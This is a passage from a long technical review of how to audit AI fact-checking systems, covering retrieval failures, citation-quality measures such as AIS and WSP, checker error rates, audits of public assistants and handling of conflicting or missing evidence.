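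Most of the errors came from the attribution rule, which is triggered when a claim contains a word from a list of reporting words. One claim said officials had declared the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County by a certain date. The word "declared" triggered the review, which rejected a correct refutation even though a passage stated that the county had no confirmed cases on that date. Another claim said that 35% of revenue "goes to states" in Nigeria, and the program treated "states" as a verb. Without the saved verdicts, these errors would have looked like excessive caution by the judge.

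The six-point loss is a fairly reliable measurement because it compares the same replies before and after validation, so the small differences that Pavlíček and colleagues saw between repeated runs don't affect it. But it is specific to these rules and this model. Across the ten judges, which ran without the attribution rule, the net effect of validation ranged from four correct verdicts gained to fifteen lost. The judge that lost fifteen often returned *supported* while reporting that the evidence covered too little of the claim, and the coverage rule rejected those verdicts. The same rule changed nothing in the main comparison, so an operator who replaces the judging model should measure the rules' effect again.

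A benchmark also doesn't measure whether the rules serve their purpose, which is to stop the system from asserting what it can't tie to a passage. Some operators might reasonably accept a few lost verdicts in exchange for that.

### When the evidence is hard to find

With the full collections, accuracy after a single search fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. Tracing the annotated evidence shows that errors are distributed very differently than in the small stores.

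| Errors on claims with annotated evidence | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store, but not among the candidates | 0 | 28 |
| Among the candidates, but dropped by selection | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence in the packet, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The second column doesn't prove that search causes most errors on real claims. For AVeriTeC, the measure changed from the annotators' written answers to the web pages they cited, and a packet can contain part of a page without the relevant part. Missing evidence also doesn't prove that search caused the error. For 60 AVeriTeC claims, at least one cited page was absent from the collection, and the system still got 23 of them right. It may have found other good evidence, used parametric knowledge or guessed, and the trace doesn't show which.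 On the 39 claims whose cited pages were all in the collection, the number of correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13.

Nearly all the accuracy lost in moving from the small store to all of Wikipedia was on claims labeled *not enough information*, where correct answers fell from 49 of 65 to 14. Claims with annotated evidence produced 27 errors in both conditions. For 39 of the 65 claims, the small store had contained nothing on the subject, which made abstaining easy. With all of Wikipedia available, the judge usually found something and returned a decisive verdict. Nobody checked these verdicts, and some may be justified by pages that the annotators missed.

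More elaborate search did not recover the losses. A tool-using agent that chose its own searches, making eight to eleven model calls per claim, scored higher than a single search on FEVER and AVeriTeC and lower on FEVER 2.0, but all three differences were within statistical uncertainty. On 714 Wikipedia claims that the researchers had not used before, the agent scored 1.5 points lower than the single search, again not a clear difference.

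Those 714 claims matter because the researchers had used all 293 original claims while developing the system. They had also read its errors on two of the datasets when writing earlier rules, which they switched off for this study. The results could therefore be too favourable or distort comparisons between components, and the size of the effect is unknown. The main results also come from one small model. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so its error rates are a poor guide to theirs, although an auditor could trace their evidence and verdicts in the same way.

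### Rating models stage by stage

Lin and colleagues compared 16 larger models from 2024 and 2025, including several from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They studied how well each model performs at each stage, whereas Pavlíček and colleagues studied where particular verdicts went wrong. Every model ran the whole pipeline on complex claims from a pool of 400. A panel of four models then compared the outputs of two anonymous models at a time, judging first the sub-claims, then the evidence summaries, then the justifications. The researchers turned the wins and losses into ratings like those used in chess.

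The models' ratings often did not match the accuracy of their verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 66.5%, but ranked fourth in the overall ratings. DeepSeek-R1 ranked second with an accuracy of only 55.1%, while Llama 4 Maverick ranked twelfth with 60.9%. OpenAI's o3 led at every stage. The gap between its overall rating and Gemini's implies that the panel would prefer o3's work about 80% of the time, although Gemini's verdicts were correct slightly more often.

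Lin and colleagues argue that accuracy hides poor work at earlier stages. Another explanation is that the panel rewards work that looks thorough. The panel agreed with human experts on 75% of a sample of 100 comparisons, so either explanation is possible. All four panel members were also competitors, although none judged its own output.

The stage ratings are also not fully independent. Each model wrote its evidence summary from its own sub-claims and its justification from its own summary, so splitting the claim poorly could lower all three ratings. To rate one stage fairly, an evaluator has to hold the earlier stages fixed, as the ten-judge experiment does by giving every judge the same packet.

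### Finding the faulty step in a recorded run

If an operator saves every step, a model can search the record for the error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general AI agents rather than fact-checkers. The task was to find the decisive error, defined as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. On 184 failed runs, a model that simply read the whole record identified the exact step in only 15% to 18% of cases. DeFA first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards through that map. This raised the best result to 52.7%. On 300 runs from a second benchmark, which contained planted errors, it reached 80.3%.

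Search errors may be particularly hard to find this way. *AgentHallu* (2026), which also tested models as diagnosticians, found that among retrieval errors, those that began with a misdirected query were the hardest for every model to locate. The models were also more likely to confuse these errors with later steps. In a fact-checker, such a query could return accurate passages about the wrong subject, and the first visible sign might be the judge's abstention.

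Deng and colleagues studied only failed runs. Their method starts from a known wrong result, so it would never examine the Acme run in which a misreading cancelled out the error from a bad search. To find such cases, an auditor also has to inspect a sample of correct verdicts.

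## Does the cited evidence support the verdict?

An auditor can begin inspecting a correct verdict by checking its citations. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement it is attached to. Anyone who can open the source can check this without access to the model or its logs.

Rashkin and colleagues (2023) set out the usual standard, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2025) summarises its test. An annotator puts "according to the source" in front of a statement and decides whether the source fully supports the result. If the source is a passage stating that Mira was born in Alder, "According to the source, Mira was born in Alder" passes. "According to the source, Mira was born in France" fails because the passage doesn't give Alder's country, and annotators who know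 where Alder is must ignore that knowledge.

The annotator judges what the statement means in context. A justification might contain the sentence "It is a city in France", which nobody can check without knowing that "it" is Alder. The AIS framework uses the term "explicature" for a version of the sentence that makes sense on its own. Writing explicatures is slow and costly, so most automatic checks compare the sentence as written with the source.

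AIS doesn't test whether the source is right. If a passage wrongly places Alder in France, a citation to it for that claim still counts as correct.

### Precision and recall on a five-sentence justification

Xing and colleagues credit Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) with introducing the evaluation of citation quality. It usually rests on two measures:

- **citation recall** = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need support
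- **citation precision** = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Some statements need several passages to support them. In the version of precision used here, a citation that gives partial support counts if the statement's citations fully support it together but none does alone.

Suppose the Acme justification has five sentences, each of which needs support.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
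|---|---|---|---|
| Mira founded Acme. | Founder | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Mira was born in Alder. | Birth | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Alder is a city in France. | Birth | No | 0 of 1 |
| Acme's founder was therefore born in France. | Founder, birth, Alder | Yes, together | 3 of 3 |
| Mira still lives in France. | None | No | 0 of 0 |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 5/6, or 83%. The packet contains the passage that proves the third sentence, but the model cited the wrong one. The fifth sentence has no citation, so it lowers recall but doesn't affect precision.

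A system could raise its recall to 4/5 by citing all three passages after every sentence, because the third sentence would then have its supporting evidence. But precision would fall to 6/15, or 40%, and a reader would have to open three sources to check each simple fact. Both measures are therefore worth reporting.

Neither measure weights sentences by how much the verdict depends on them. A justification has a recall of 80% whether its only unsupported sentence is "Mira still lives in France" or "Acme's founder was therefore born in France", but the first error is harmless and the second leaves the verdict without support. Someone auditing a verdict should first check the sentences it depends on.

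### Benchmark scores that require evidence

The main benchmarks address this by giving no credit for a correct label unless the system also found adequate evidence.

FEVER's strict score, from Thorne and colleagues, requires the right label and, for *supported* and *refuted* claims, at least one complete set of the annotators' evidence sentences. Returning only one sentence from a two-sentence set earns no credit. Claims labelled *not enough information* need only the right label. The original FEVER system labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but got only 31.87% right under the strict score.

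Exact matching suits FEVER's fixed copy of Wikipedia, but on the open web many pages can establish the same fact in different words. For AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore compare wording. They match each of the annotators' question-answer pairs with at most one from the system, and score each match with METEOR, which measures word overlap and recognises word stems and synonyms. They use the set of matches with the highest total score and divide that total by the number of annotated pairs. A verdict receives credit only if its label is right and the result reaches a threshold, usually 0.25.

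A verdict can pass this threshold with incomplete evidence. Suppose the annotators wrote three question-answer pairs for the Acme claim, and a system returned only the two about the founder and the birthplace, with METEOR scores of 0.5 and 0.4. The evidence score is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.30, so a *supported* verdict gets full credit even though neither pair shows that Alder is in France. Word overlap also handles negation badly, because "Alder is in France" and "Alder is not in France" share almost all their words.

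Ev2R (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2026) compares facts instead of wording. A language model splits the annotators' evidence and the system's evidence into single facts, then counts the facts in each set that the other set supports. In the Acme example, the system would have two of the three annotated facts, and the missing one would be easy to identify. Ev2R combines this comparison with a second score for how reliably the evidence leads to the right verdict. The second score would be easy to fool on its own. *The Warrant Gap* cites Ev2R's warning that systems can game such scores with superficial features of the wording.

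All three scores rely at least partly on evidence that annotators collected in advance. They can penalise a system for finding a better source than the annotators did, and they don't work for claims that nobody has annotated. Auditing a live fact-checker requires tests that use only its own output.

### Hiding the citations and restoring them

Xing and colleagues designed one such test for fact-checking justifications. They took 100 claims from PolitiHop, a dataset of political claims with numbered evidence passages, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 write justifications with citations. These models are now several generations old. For each claim, the researchers picked one passage at random and deleted every citation to it. They then showed five annotators the altered justification, the claim, the verdict and all the evidence, and asked them to highlight every sentence that should cite the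 chosen passage.

One claim was that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. The justification had a sentence that cited a passage stating that Facebook makes no such donations. With the citation hidden, an annotator might highlight that sentence and also a later one about how harmless such posts seem. The test scores this choice as follows:

- **precision** = correctly highlighted sentences ÷ all highlighted sentences = 1/2
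- **recall** = correctly highlighted sentences ÷ all sentences that had cited the passage = 1/1
- **F1**, the harmonic mean of the two = 2/3.

These measures show how well people can work out where the citations were. The reasoning is that a careful reader should be able to put a correctly placed citation back. Despite their names, they are different from citation precision and recall.

Annotators restored GPT-4's citations with an average F1 of 0.63 when people had selected the evidence and 0.74 when GPT-4 had selected it. LLaMA2 scored 0.49 in both cases, partly because it copied example citations from its instructions. Scores varied widely between claims, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 for GPT-4.

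The test is better suited to comparing systems than to estimating how many citations are wrong, so an F1 of 0.74 doesn't mean that a quarter of them were. A misplaced citation can lower the score, but so can an annotator's mistake or a second sentence that could reasonably have cited the same passage. The prompt also told the models to use every passage, so they may have added citations to sentences that didn't need them.

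To cover every passage, the researchers replaced the annotators with models. Language models agreed with people much more closely than entailment models did, probably because the language models were given the whole justification and the entailment models were given each sentence alone. With GPT-4 as the judge, 31% of GPT-4's justifications had accurate citations throughout when people had selected the evidence, and 9% did when GPT-4 had selected it. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the figures for the same justifications were 66% and 35%. Because the choice of judge changes the results this much, such percentages are hard to interpret unless the report names the judge.

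Xing and colleagues conclude that evidence selected by people leads to better citations. All six model judges agreed, but the human annotators had scored GPT-4 higher with its own selection. Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to the annotators having tested only one passage per claim, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also preferred the human selection when it judged one passage per claim. The conclusion therefore depends on trusting the model judges over the human annotators they replaced.

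### Checking the verdict itself

Restoring citations tests individual sentences. *The Warrant Gap* tests the verdict, using a measure called the Warranted Supports Proportion (WSP). An entailment model reads the text that a system cited for a *supported* verdict and decides whether this text establishes the whole claim:

WSP = *supported* verdicts whose cited text entails the claim ÷ all *supported* verdicts

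A *supported* verdict with no recoverable citation counts as a failure. *The Warrant Gap* applied the measure to three small open models, each of which gave a verdict and cited a span of evidence in a single step. The table shows the accuracy of all verdicts and the WSP of the *supported* ones. In the 5PILS and DP datasets, each claim comes with several retrieved documents.

| Model | FEVER | SciFact | 5PILS | DP |
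|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% / 68.7% | 69.7% / 48.1% | 71.8% / 50.2% | 57.9% / 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 81.7% / 47.8% | 67.6% / 29.9% | 76.4% / 34.9% | 67.4% / 29.7% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 88.7% / 49.7% | 76.1% / 40.0% | 74.8% / 44.8% | 61.9% / 37.2% |

WSP is lower than accuracy in all twelve cases, often by more than 30 points. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 95.1% accuracy on part of the FEVER data but a WSP of 55.3%, so higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better citations.

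*The Warrant Gap* sorts the failures into types that are useful to anyone checking citations by hand. The cited text may concern the wrong person or event. It may concern the right one but give a different date, quantity or action, as in a 5PILS example where the verdict was correct but the cited span supported a different date. Several passages may each support part of the claim without describing the same situation. The Acme packet would fail this way if the Mira who founded Acme and the Mira born in Alder were two people. The cited text may also entail the claim but omit context that defeats it, which a check limited to the cited text can't detect.

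Part of the shortfall has causes other than bad evidence. For FEVER and SciFact, the researchers gave each fact-checking model only the sentence that the annotators had selected as evidence, and compared the WSP judgements with the annotators' labels. When the entailment model accepted a citation, the annotators had labelled the claim *supported* in about 98% of cases. But the entailment model accepted only 59% of the citations for verdicts that the annotators agreed were *supported*. Since the fact-checking model had been given the right sentence, a rejection here means either that it quoted too little of the sentence or that the entailment model was too strict. Passing the check is therefore strong evidence that a citation is good, but failing it is only a reason to examine the citation. *The Warrant Gap* recommends using WSP to compare systems under the same checker, not as an absolute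 measure of how many verdicts are warranted.

5PILS and DP have no equivalent comparison because they lack sentence-level annotations. The closest is an audit of 100 of Qwen3-4B's citations across the four datasets, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Gemini's judgements matched the WSP judgement 86% of the time, and it estimated that 58% of the citations supported their claims.

A system can also score well on WSP by rarely returning *supported*. If it returns *supported* for only one claim in a thousand and cites good evidence for that one, its WSP is 100%. Accuracy reveals this problem, so the two measures should be reported together. WSP also leaves out *refuted* verdicts. An auditor could test those by checking whether the cited text contradicts the claim.

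Improving a model's citations sometimes lowers its accuracy. The re-scoring method that *The Warrant Gap* proposes raised Gemma's WSP on FEVER from 49.7% to 59.3% but lowered its accuracy from 88.7% to 78.7%. The trade-off was much better for Qwen3-14B, whose WSP rose from 55.3% to 79.1% while its accuracy fell by about one point.

### How often the checkers are wrong

Fact-checkers produce far more citations than people can read, so most large audits will need an automatic checker, whose errors will affect the result. MiniCheck introduced the main public test of such checkers, LLM-AggreFact. Its test set contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each paired with a document and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. The sources include news summaries, meeting summaries, Wikipedia citations and long answers written by models. The checker receives the document, so the test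 involves no search.

LLM-AggreFact uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50%. The final score is the unweighted mean over the 11 datasets, so a dataset of 358 claims counts as much as one of 16,371.

The best averages in November 2026 were about 79.5%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.51% for their own commercial system, which combines three models under fixed rules, and 79.45% for nimble-v4-max, the best single model on the public leaderboard. The difference doesn't show that either is better, because the 95% interval around the first figure is about two points wide. The top five published models are within a point of one another.

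Scores vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of text. The leading systems score around 90% on REVEAL, which tests steps in a chain of reasoning, but about 60% on ExpertQA, which consists of answers to specialists' questions. Accepting every claim in ExpertQA would score only ten points lower. Either ExpertQA's claims are unusually hard to check or its labels are unreliable, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. The labels for all 11 datasets are public, so some models may have been trained on them.

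Hobbs and Hinson also tested two unnamed commercial checkers separately. On average, each checker accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson used a single prompt of their own, so the checkers' makers might get better results.

Suppose an auditor runs a checker with these rates on 1,000 citations, of which 100 are bad.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
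|---|---|---|---|
| Bad citations | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| Good citations | 99 | 801 | 900 |
| Total | 166 | 834 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 166 citations, but only 67 of them, or 40%, are bad. The other 99 are good, but someone still has to reread them. Of the 834 that pass, 33 are bad, so a pass raises the chance that a citation is good from 90% to 96%. A pass is therefore useful, but not reliable enough for a verdict that could damage someone's reputation.

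A flag is more likely to be right when bad citations are common. If 500 of the 1,000 were bad, the same checker would flag 390, and 86% of those flags would be right. A checker that seems excellent on a benchmark with many bad citations can therefore produce mostly false alarms on the output of a system that rarely makes them.

The third model Hobbs and Hinson tested was stricter. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it accepted 79.7% of supported claims and caught 79.5% of unsupported ones. On the original 1,000 citations, it would miss about 20 bad ones instead of 33, but it would flag about 262 citations in total, of which fewer than a third would be bad. It would create far more work for a reviewer, and its balanced accuracy is only slightly higher than that of the other two checkers.

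The error rates also distort estimates of how often a system cites badly. In the first example, an auditor who reported the share of flagged citations would announce an error rate of 16.6% when the true rate is 10%. Even if every citation were good, the checker would flag 11%. With known error rates the auditor can correct the estimate:

true share of bad citations = (share flagged − 0.11) ÷ (0.67 − 0.11)

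For a flagged share of 0.166 this gives 0.10, as it should. The correction works only if the checker makes errors as often on the audited text as it did on the benchmark, which is doubtful. Across the 11 datasets, the two commercial checkers caught between 33% and 89% of unsupported claims. Both did worst on multi-sentence summaries of long news articles, where the error was typically a single wrong detail. Justifications that combine several sources could easily have errors of this kind. It is safer to have people read a random sample of both the flagged and the passed citations and calculate the rates from that.

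### Citations in public assistants

Most people who encounter automated answers with citations see them in a search engine or chatbot rather than a dedicated fact-checker. The largest case is Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical answers, puts Google's audience at 2.5 billion people a month.

Xu and Iqbal (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent 55,393 trending queries to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They split the answers into 98,020 single claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them, with omission the most common kind of failure. The quality of a source had little to do with whether it supported the claim, so an auditor has to read the page even when the domain is respected. The two commercial checkers would wrongly flag the same share of good citations,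 so at this level an audit's result depends heavily on the error rates of whoever or whatever made the judgements.

The largest recent audit by human judges is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised with the BBC. In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers to news questions from four chatbots (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) in 14 languages. About a third of the answers had serious sourcing problems. The accompanying announcement, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), reports that journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers and found at least one significant issue of any kind in 45%.

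According to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with fewer than 25% for each of the other assistants. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025 from free versions that their makers have since replaced several times.

The two rates, a third of answers and 11% of claims, are closer than they look. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, 30% of three-claim answers and 44% of five-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. The two audits also differ in their questions, products and standards, and the EBU counts only serious problems, so the comparison shows only that the results are compatible. A reader choosing between systems should find out whether an error rate is per claim, per citation or per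 answer.

Some statements that seem unsupported have a source that the assistant didn't cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with the search logs. A noticeable share of the claims matched pages that the search had returned but the assistant hadn't cited. An auditor with only the published answer would count such a claim as unsupported, but with the search log could find the right page and treat the problem as a missing citation. Other claims matched no page and probably came from parametric knowledge, and these were often inaccurate.

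A correct citation can still lead to a poor source. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 real queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and estimate that about 16% of the cited sources were AI-generated. Such a page may be accurate, and a claim that matches it passes the AIS test. But if a model generated the page without checking anything, the citation gives the reader little more than another model's unchecked output. The fact-checkers' code addresses this by requiring primary sources, but none of the citation measures reward their use.

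## Missing and conflicting evidence

Every citation in a fact-check can be correct while the verdict is wrong, because citations show only the evidence the system used. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from HerO, the runner-up in a 2024 fact-checking competition based on AVeriTeC. The claim was that 52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas. HerO judged the claim refuted based on a source that put the urban share at 36% in 2008, although its search had also retrieved a newer source that explicitly supported 52%.

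HerO's citation passes the AIS test, since the source does give 36% for 2008. A careful reader could object that a 2008 figure is poor evidence about the current population, but this objection only weakens the verdict to *not enough information*. To learn that the right label was *supported*, the reader has to see the newer source, which the citation doesn't lead to.

### Four kinds of omission

A verdict can lack evidence for four reasons. Suppose the Acme checker returns *supported*, but an auditor suspects Alder is in Belgium.

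| Omission | What happened in the Acme case | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Never found | A page placing Alder in Belgium exists, but no query returned it | A fresh search with different queries |
| Found but dropped | The search returned the page, but selection left it out of the packet | The full list of candidates |
| Read but ignored | The page was in the packet, and the judge returned *supported* anyway | The packet, with the judge's stance on each passage |
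| Absent from the world | Nobody has published a page that contradicts the claim | Nothing conclusive, though repeated failed searches make it more likely |

In the Nigerian case, the judge appears to have read the newer source but ignored it, since He and colleagues blame the model for failing to reconcile the two figures. The published verdict would have looked the same if the selection step had removed that source before the judge saw it.

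Whether a system finds the evidence depends heavily on its queries. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of searching for evidence on the same 20 claims. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6 of them, and searching with model-generated questions found it for 9. Questions written by annotators found it for 16, and a long list of queries that also drew on the annotators' answers found it for 19. The sample is small, but the gap between 9 and 16 suggests that automatic systems often search with the wrong questions.

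Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, measured the combined loss of accuracy from evidence that systems fail to find and evidence that they find but discard. When they gave two Llama 3.1 models the annotators' evidence instead of retrieved evidence, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points across four benchmarks. Bad evidence can also make verdicts less accurate than no evidence. On ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media claims with a store of 394,269 scientific abstracts, the larger model's accuracy fell from 54% without evidence to 35% with retrieved abstracts. Some of that fall may be because the model properly declined to give a verdict when the abstracts were irrelevant.

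In the shared task, each claim came with an average of 593 readable web pages, but the systems submitted only about nine documents per claim. Human evaluators rated 79% of the submitted evidence as mostly or very relevant, but found that 41% of it covered very little or none of the annotators' evidence. Low coverage isn't always a fault, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, but it means relevant evidence can still lack what an annotator needed.

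Sometimes the evidence does not exist yet. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, recall that in April 2020 Facebook was removing posts that called COVID-19 man-made. It allowed them again in May 2021, after the idea of a laboratory origin had begun to attract serious attention. The information available about the claim had changed. A verdict therefore holds only as of a date, and a correct verdict of *not enough information* can become wrong as new evidence appears.

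Lu and Setiawan tested how much later evidence helps. They gave Qwen3-14B, a small open model, 2,513 AVeriTeC claims labelled *supported* or *refuted*, first with only the evidence they could date to before the claim, then with all of it. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 84.4%. For 54% of the claims, they found no datable earlier evidence, so the model had no evidence in the first test. Some of these claims may have had earlier evidence, because about 60% of the evidence had no reliable publication date. On the claims with some datable earlier evidence, accuracy rose by 3.1 points.

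Akhtar and colleagues write that evidence in the AVeriTeC benchmark had to be available before the claim was made. But of the 2,232 pieces of evidence that Lu and Setiawan could date from the page itself, 419 were newer than the claim.

### How systems handle unsettled claims

In the second AVeriTeC shared task, almost no system recognised missing or mixed evidence reliably. Seven teams built systems from open-weights models that had to run on a single graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim. The organisers tested the systems on 1,000 claims from 2024. A correct label counted only if the system's evidence covered more than half of the annotated facts, as measured by Ev2R.

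| Correct label | Share of claims | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 22.2% | 22% | 27% |
| Refuted | 71.9% | 28% | 40% |
| Not enough evidence | 4.2% | 3% | 10% |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 1.7% | 2% | 6% |

Four of the seven teams scored zero on both of the last two labels. The best score on conflicting claims was 6% of 17, or about one claim. Teams had little reason to do better, because a system that never used either label could lose at most 5.9 points overall. Some teams left the labels out altogether. Unsettled claims are probably more common in everyday use, because fact-checkers tend to publish articles about claims they can settle.

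The requirement to match the annotators' evidence may have lowered these scores. A human evaluation avoided this problem by having evaluators, most of them from competing teams, judge the evidence each system had retrieved. The systems still returned *supported* or *refuted* 70% of the time when the evaluators thought the evidence was insufficient, and 88% of the time when they thought it was conflicting. This part of the evaluation covered only 198 pieces of evidence, but the errors are too frequent for the scoring rule alone to explain them.

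### Judges that choose a side

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested newer models as judges and gave them the annotators' evidence, so that no search error could explain a wrong verdict. The sample had 285 AVeriTeC claims, of which the benchmark labels 150 *conflicting* and 35 *not enough evidence*. The main prompt pushed the judges towards the *conflicting* label. It described four situations that call for the label, ruled out reducing such cases to *refuted*, and included three worked examples, all with the verdict *conflicting*. A neutral prompt only named the four labels and briefly explained each. The table shows how often each judge returned *supported* or *refuted* anyway.

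| Judge | Conflicting claims, main prompt | Conflicting claims, neutral prompt | Insufficient-evidence claims, main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 20% |

A panel of three older models that decided by majority vote chose a side on 19% of the conflicting claims. One of these claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel returned *refuted* with an average confidence of 0.96, so a rule that sends low-confidence verdicts to a person would not have caught the error. In about half of the panel's errors, one model chose neither side and the other two outvoted it, which an auditor can't see from the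 panel's verdict alone.

Xu then asked the judges, in a separate conversation, whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. Both models rarely reported a conflict where the evidence was one-sided. The other two judges answered too inconsistently for their results to count. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 could therefore identify most of these conflicts when asked, but the test does not show that they had identified them while choosing a verdict.

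Making the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, list the evidence on each side before deciding reduced its errors on conflicting claims from 29% to 18%, but raised its false *conflicting* labels on one-sided claims from 9% to 20%. Much of the improvement therefore came from using the label more often, regardless of the evidence.

These error rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, which Xu could not confirm. Two reviewers read 20 of the claims and picked those where the verdict should preserve the conflict. One picked three and the other picked two, with none in common. The mask claim shows why people might disagree, since a fact-checker could reasonably call it false and mention the exception in the text. The results are stronger evidence that judges leave exceptions out of their verdicts than that those verdicts are wrong.

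Systems can also wrongly report that evidence is conflicting or missing. In the system that He and colleagues propose, one model argues for the claim, another against it, and a third moderates and gives the verdict. Before training, a moderator based on Llama 3.1 wrongly returned *conflicting evidence* at a rate of 26.2% and *not enough evidence* at 9.4%. Training reduced these rates to 1.5% and 2.0%, but the moderator could have achieved part of this reduction by learning that both labels are rare. An evaluation should therefore report false alarms and missed cases together, and record which abstentions came from a validation rule rather than the judge. The evidence ledger of Chen and colleagues has a separate label for mixed evidence but also performs poorly on such cases.

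### When several sources are really one

A packet can look well supported because several pages repeat the same report. Suppose a typical source gives the wrong birthplace for Mira 10% of the time. Two independent sources would both be wrong only 1% of the time, but if the second copied the first, both would be wrong 10% of the time. The fact-checkers' code calls for more than one source, but a program that only counts web addresses would count the copy as a second source.

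Lu and Setiawan remove pages that have the same address or nearly identical text (an overlap of at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). This catches a news agency report that several papers reprint word for word. It would usually miss two articles that different journalists wrote from one press release, so an auditor also has to trace where each page got its information.

A correct verdict does not show that the evidence was correct. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, using the paper's proposed method, reached the correct verdict for 67% of claims with correct evidence and 55% with incorrect evidence.

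Independence matters most when the search returns a published fact-check of the same claim. This is often the best result for a user, because a professional has already checked the claim. But the system is then repeating a verdict rather than reaching its own, and a news story about the fact-check adds no further evidence. Finding published fact-checks during testing also makes the results hard to interpret, because new claims don't have them. Lu and Setiawan therefore removed fact-checking sites from their evidence.

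This problem affects the best-known argument for giving fact-checkers a curated collection of sources. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on about 6,100 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated on a six-point scale. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and date from early 2025 or before. Some could search the web. In a second run, every model also received summaries of the PolitiFact articles that best matched the claim. The scores are macro-F1.

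| Model | Without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is access to the right information rather than reasoning, and that web search does not reliably provide that information. Search helped GPT-4o a great deal and Gemini not at all, which supports the conclusion about search. The conclusion about the models' main weakness is less secure, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary of the matching article was among the top six for 98% of claims. A model could score well by finding the right summary and copying its rating, although the small Llama model usually failed even with the summaries.

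Without the summaries, GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers, so some of its results also came from looking up an existing fact-check. The study is therefore a good reason to check a database of existing fact-checks first. It doesn't show how much a curated collection of statistics and court records would help with a claim that nobody has checked, and DeVerna and colleagues note that they did not test breaking news. The models should have abstained when the matching summary was missing, but they did so unreliably.

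### What an auditor needs from the search

To tell the four omissions apart, an auditor first needs the queries, including those that returned nothing, with the date and the place searched. The wording of the queries can reveal a one-sided search. For example, "Acme founder born in France" is worded to find confirmation, while "Where was Acme's founder born?" could turn up any country.

The auditor also needs the rejected passages, with their ranks and the reason for the cut-off. For the Nigerian claim, the candidate list and the packet together would show the newer figure and whether it reached the judge. If it did, the auditor would next inspect the stance the judge gave that passage.

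The rule for stopping the search is easy to overlook. FZIGOT, a team in the shared task, had its system search again only when the provisional verdict was *not enough evidence*, up to a fixed number of rounds. This saves time by ending the search at the first decisive verdict, but if the first round returns only supporting pages, the system never looks for a rebuttal. A safer rule would require at least one search for evidence against the provisional verdict.

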